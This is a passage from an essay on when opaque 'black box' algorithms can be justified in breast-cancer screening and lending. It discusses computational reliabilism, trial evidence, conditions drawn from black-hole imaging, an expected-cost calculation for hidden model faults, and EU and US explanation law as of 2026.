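An explanation is less useful to the woman with the X-ray. It can't give her recourse, because she can't change her tissue to get a different result, although she can ask for another reading. The English citizens' juries similarly preferred accuracy in medicine but explanations in hiring and criminal justice.

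### Good results without known causes

A more permissive approach is to judge a black box by its results and by how much harm its mistakes do. If a mistake does little harm compared with the benefit of a right answer, the user needs little justification for relying on the black box. A materials scientist who has to outline thousands of grains in microscope images can let a neural network do it, since a few misplaced pixels matter less than saving weeks of a student's time.

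Even when mistakes are serious, a black box may be the best choice if it makes fewer than any available alternative. Researchers can also use one to get ideas, which they then test by other means. For example, a network trained on photographs of the retina could distinguish men's eyes from women's, a difference that specialists had not noticed and could then investigate.

Mistakes about loans and cancer seriously harm the people they affect, so a black box can't be justified in either case on the ground that errors do little harm. It could be justified in both cases if it gives the best results, but someone has to show that it does.

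Medicine offers a good precedent for relying on results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilizes mood. Plausible causal theories have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the disease from returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. If accuracy protects patients, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is interpretable is accepting avoidable deaths, unless interpretability brings a benefit large enough to make up for them.

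This precedent gives stronger support to the breast-screening network, which has been through a large randomised trial, than to most networks, which have not. A drug is also the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a network's inputs change and its maker releases new versions. The asthma rule from the pneumonia project shows that a prediction can be accurate but dangerous to act on. Drug trials avoid this problem because they measure what happens to the patients who get the treatment.

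The lender could run something like a trial. Suppose its network refuses 20,000 applicants a year, and the lender gives loans to a random 1% of them anyway. If 190 of these 200 people repay, the network is refusing many applicants who would repay.

In *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, Rodu and Baiocchi (2023) use the term "outcome reasoning" for judging an algorithm by its results. They argue that this is the wrong way to judge algorithms for a large class of prediction problems. Lending seems to be a plausible example when the lender sees repayment outcomes only for the people it approved.

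### Reliability as a reason to believe

Durán and Formanek give the permissive view a philosophical basis in *Grounds for trust* (2019). They start from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares two good cups of espresso, one from a reliable machine and one that an unreliable machine produced by luck. The cups may taste the same, but only the reliable machine can be expected to make another good one. Computational reliabilism applies this idea to computers. If a person believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it, her belief is justified, even if she can't follow the steps.

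Goldman doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who relies on a way of checking a simulation has to be able to say why that check is reliable. They list four sources of evidence:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve and whether its results match measurements
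- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives changes in the model's assumptions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself

These checks need further support in turn, and Durán and Formanek say that they can't answer where the chain ends.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the view to medical AI and note that some of the indicators need adjusting. Verification is one example, because a network that reads X-rays doesn't solve equations that describe cancer. They also argue that using a second program to explain a black box only moves the problem, since people then need a reason to trust the second program. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations, but it has little force against a three-rule list, which needs no second program.

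Requiring a process to be right "most of the time" is not demanding enough. In the MASAI trial, about 8 in every 1,000 women in the AI group had a known cancer, and radiologists working with the network judged roughly 98.4% of women correctly. A program that cleared every woman without using the X-rays would have judged about 99.2% correctly. When the radiologists suspected cancer, they were right only about 30% of the time, finding 6.4 cancers and raising about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women.

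A claim of reliability therefore has to specify the kind of output. The woman who goes home has good reason to be relieved, because her risk of cancer has fallen from about 8 in 1,000 to 1.6 in 1,000. A woman whom the hospital calls back has good reason to come in for more tests, but not to conclude that she has cancer.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives an example in which a high score is not enough to justify believing a network's output. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals", and it reached an AUC of 0.954. Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time, which is not what an AUC measures. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, accuracy dropped to 48%, which suggests that the network had not just memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that a man's face could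 justify anyone in believing that he is a criminal.

The conclusion is right, but it is awkward for a theory that defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. Durán answers that reliability is a tendency to be right over a suitable range of cases, rather than a record of past accuracy. He would assess it by technical performance, scientific practice and acceptance by the relevant communities. This answer helps because the network may have learned some difference in how the two sets of photographs were taken, in which case it would fail on photographs from elsewhere. A user has to know something about photographs and crime to suspect this, but she doesn't have to look inside the network.

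*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states more cautiously that a reliable process gives people "defeasible" reasons to use its outputs in deciding what to do, meaning reasons that other evidence can override.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers the suggestion that a doctor who disagrees with a model should defer to whichever is more reliable, and finds that computational reliabilism can't yet resolve such disagreements. One difficulty is that average accuracy may not apply to the patient in front of her. Suppose the model is right for 90% of patients and the doctor for 85%, but for pregnant patients the figures are 60% and 80%. The doctor should then usually follow the model but trust herself when the patient is pregnant. She can do this only if someone has measured the difference, and an update to the model could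 change it.

A true output doesn't determine what to do either. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Two doctors both put safety first, but one gives antibiotics at once and the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for justified action. Likewise, a reliable estimate that the loan applicant has a 12% chance of defaulting doesn't determine whether 12% is too high.

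### Conditions from black hole imaging

Doboszewski and Elder turn this general approach into specific conditions, using black hole imaging as a hard case. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world but captures only part of the signal from a black hole. Many different images therefore fit the same measurements, and its algorithms fill the gaps with assumptions. The analysis is also slow. The famous 2019 image came from data collected in 2017, and an image from 2021 data appeared only in 2025. Neural networks could speed this up, but nobody can check the results by observing a black hole up close.

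They propose these conditions for trusting an opaque method:

- Its training data is large and varied enough to cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers track any bias that their choices introduce.
- Researchers have tested it in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
- If they use it in a new domain, its results agree with those of independent methods.

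The first three are enough in a familiar domain, such as repeated observations of the same black hole at the same resolution, but the fourth is needed for results that go beyond it.

A case from cosmology shows why the training data matters. A model learned to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, with an error of about 10%. But when trained on one family of simulations, it failed on galaxies from another.

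PRIMO, a machine-learning method that doesn't use a deep network, illustrates the fourth condition. It learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and produced a version of the 2019 image that was twice as sharp. Doboszewski and Elder wouldn't rely on details finer than the telescope can resolve, because no independent method can confirm them. They are more worried about the simulations, because no single simulation reproduces everything astronomers have observed about the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and nobody is sure why.

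Their easiest case is a search for asteroid trails in old images from the Hubble telescope. Volunteers identified 1,488 trails, and a network that learned from these found 2,487 more. Astronomers confirmed 1,701 (68%) of the network's finds. The network was useful even though they could not confirm the rest, because they could look at each find themselves.

The scan can meet the first three conditions if the training images come from women and X-ray machines like the hospital's, someone tracks how errors differ between groups, and the hospital compares the results with those of two radiologists. If the hospital buys a new kind of machine, the network may be working in a new domain, so the radiologist's agreement matters more. Her opinion is not an independent check if she has already seen the network's score, so the hospital could have her record it first, at least for a sample of women.

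A black box is harder to justify in the loan case. The lender has repayment records only for people it approved, so applicants unlike them belong to a domain the lender hasn't explored. The points table doesn't provide an independent check if the lender built it from the same records.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Human decisions are opaque too. A radiologist can't say exactly what made a shadow look suspicious, and a loan officer may not know why she distrusted an applicant. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is a double standard to demand more transparency from machines than from people, and Durán and Jongsma use this argument to defend medical AI. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors remain responsible when they use MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how one works.

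The scanner is a weak comparison because its engineers can explain it. The comparison with people is better. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have replied that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in some situations, and there are reasons to agree. A loan officer with an odd prejudice harms some of the few hundred applicants she sees in a year, while a network with the same prejudice affects everyone who applies. Another copy of the network would also repeat a mistake that a second loan officer might catch. People also have much more experience of how other people go wrong than of how networks do.

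These reasons support more testing, though not necessarily more explanation. Networks are also easier to test than people. A lender can run its network on 10,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality and count how many decisions change. It couldn't do this with a loan officer, who would soon notice. It seems fair to ask for more evidence about a network simply because the lender can get it so easily.

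Holding networks and people to the same standard would favour the network in only one of the two cases. Hospitals don't usually tell a woman why the radiologist found her X-ray clear, so requiring an explanation of the network's low score would ask more of it than of the radiologist. But if a loan officer has to give reasons for a refusal, letting a network refuse without them would hold it to a lower standard.

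### Accuracy against the risk of a hidden fault

None of these tests includes a way to compare a known gain in accuracy with the risk of a fault that nobody has found. Suppose a black box and an interpretable model would each make 100,000 decisions, and the black box is 1.4 points more accurate, the same gap as in the kidney study. It then makes 1,400 fewer ordinary errors. But there is a probability p that it has a hidden fault, which would cause 1,000 additional errors, each five times as costly as an ordinary one. Measured in ordinary errors,

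gain from the black box: 1,400

expected cost of the fault: p × 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 × p

The two are equal when p is 1,400 ÷ 5,000, or 28%. If the fault is more likely than that, the interpretable model has the lower expected cost. The threshold changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Interpretable model is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| The accuracy gap is 0.3 points | 6% |
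| Each serious error costs ten times as much as an ordinary one | 14% |
| Monitoring finds and fixes the fault after a quarter of the decisions | Never |

In the last row, the fault causes only 250 serious errors, which cost 1,250, so the black box is the better choice even if the fault is certain. A hospital that checks outcomes quickly can therefore accept more risk than one that doesn't.

Nobody knows p, but tests can change a reasonable estimate of it. Suppose the hospital starts at 40%, and a trial would reveal the fault 80% of the time if it existed. If the trial finds nothing, the estimate falls to

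(0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6) = 12%

which is below the threshold. A test that couldn't have revealed the fault leaves the estimate at 40%. Accuracy tests on old hospital records were like this for the asthma rule.

The calculation ignores the hidden faults that an interpretable model can also have, so the threshold should apply to the difference between the two models' probabilities of having them. Some of the 1,400 errors apparently avoided may not be avoided in practice, as with the asthma rule. The calculation treats the 1,000 serious errors the same whether they are spread evenly or all fall on one group, although the second would be much less fair. The factor of five is a moral judgement as well as an estimate. The calculation also leaves out the applicant's claim to a reason.

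Even so, the calculation gives different results for the two cases. The lender gains almost nothing from its network, so even a small risk of a hidden fault counts against using it. For the scan, the gain over any interpretable model is probably large, and a trial has lowered the risk.

### The law in late 2026

Neither the European Union nor the United States has adopted a general ban like the one Rudin proposes. Their laws mostly require explanations, human control or information about performance.

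The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to get "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rudin complained that it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate or complete. The EU's Court of Justice answered part of this question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit too poor.

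The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, so a rationalisation would not be enough. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough either. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to Woodward's standard. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The refused loan applicant could use this ruling if the decision was automated, but the reading of the scan isn't fully automated, because a radiologist reads it too.

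The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and normally does the same for AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Article 13 requires developers to make such systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can override or stop the system and who know about the tendency to trust it too much. Neither article requires an interpretable model. A developer could probably satisfy both with good documentation and test results, so the articles are closer to computational reliabilism than to Rudin's ban.

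Article 86 also gives a person the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right covers credit assessment but not ordinary medical devices, so the loan applicant would have it but the woman with the X-ray would not.

An amending law has postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, as *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it probably has little practical effect before then.

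In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, whatever kind of model the lender uses. The Act doesn't cover the scan, but for loans it comes close to Robbins's test, because a lender that can't identify the reasons for its network's decisions has no obvious lawful way to use the network to refuse applicants.

The reasons can be very brief. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. But the reasons must be factors that the lender actually used. One accepted way to choose them is to list the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for people who only just passed.

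With a points table, this takes only subtraction. With a network, the lender needs a post hoc method to produce comparable scores, and a score doesn't reliably show whether changing a factor would help. The refused applicant's letter might list "debt repayments" and "length of employment". The second would at least prompt her to check how long the lender thinks she has been in her job, but she wouldn't know that the limit on her repayments was $1,200.
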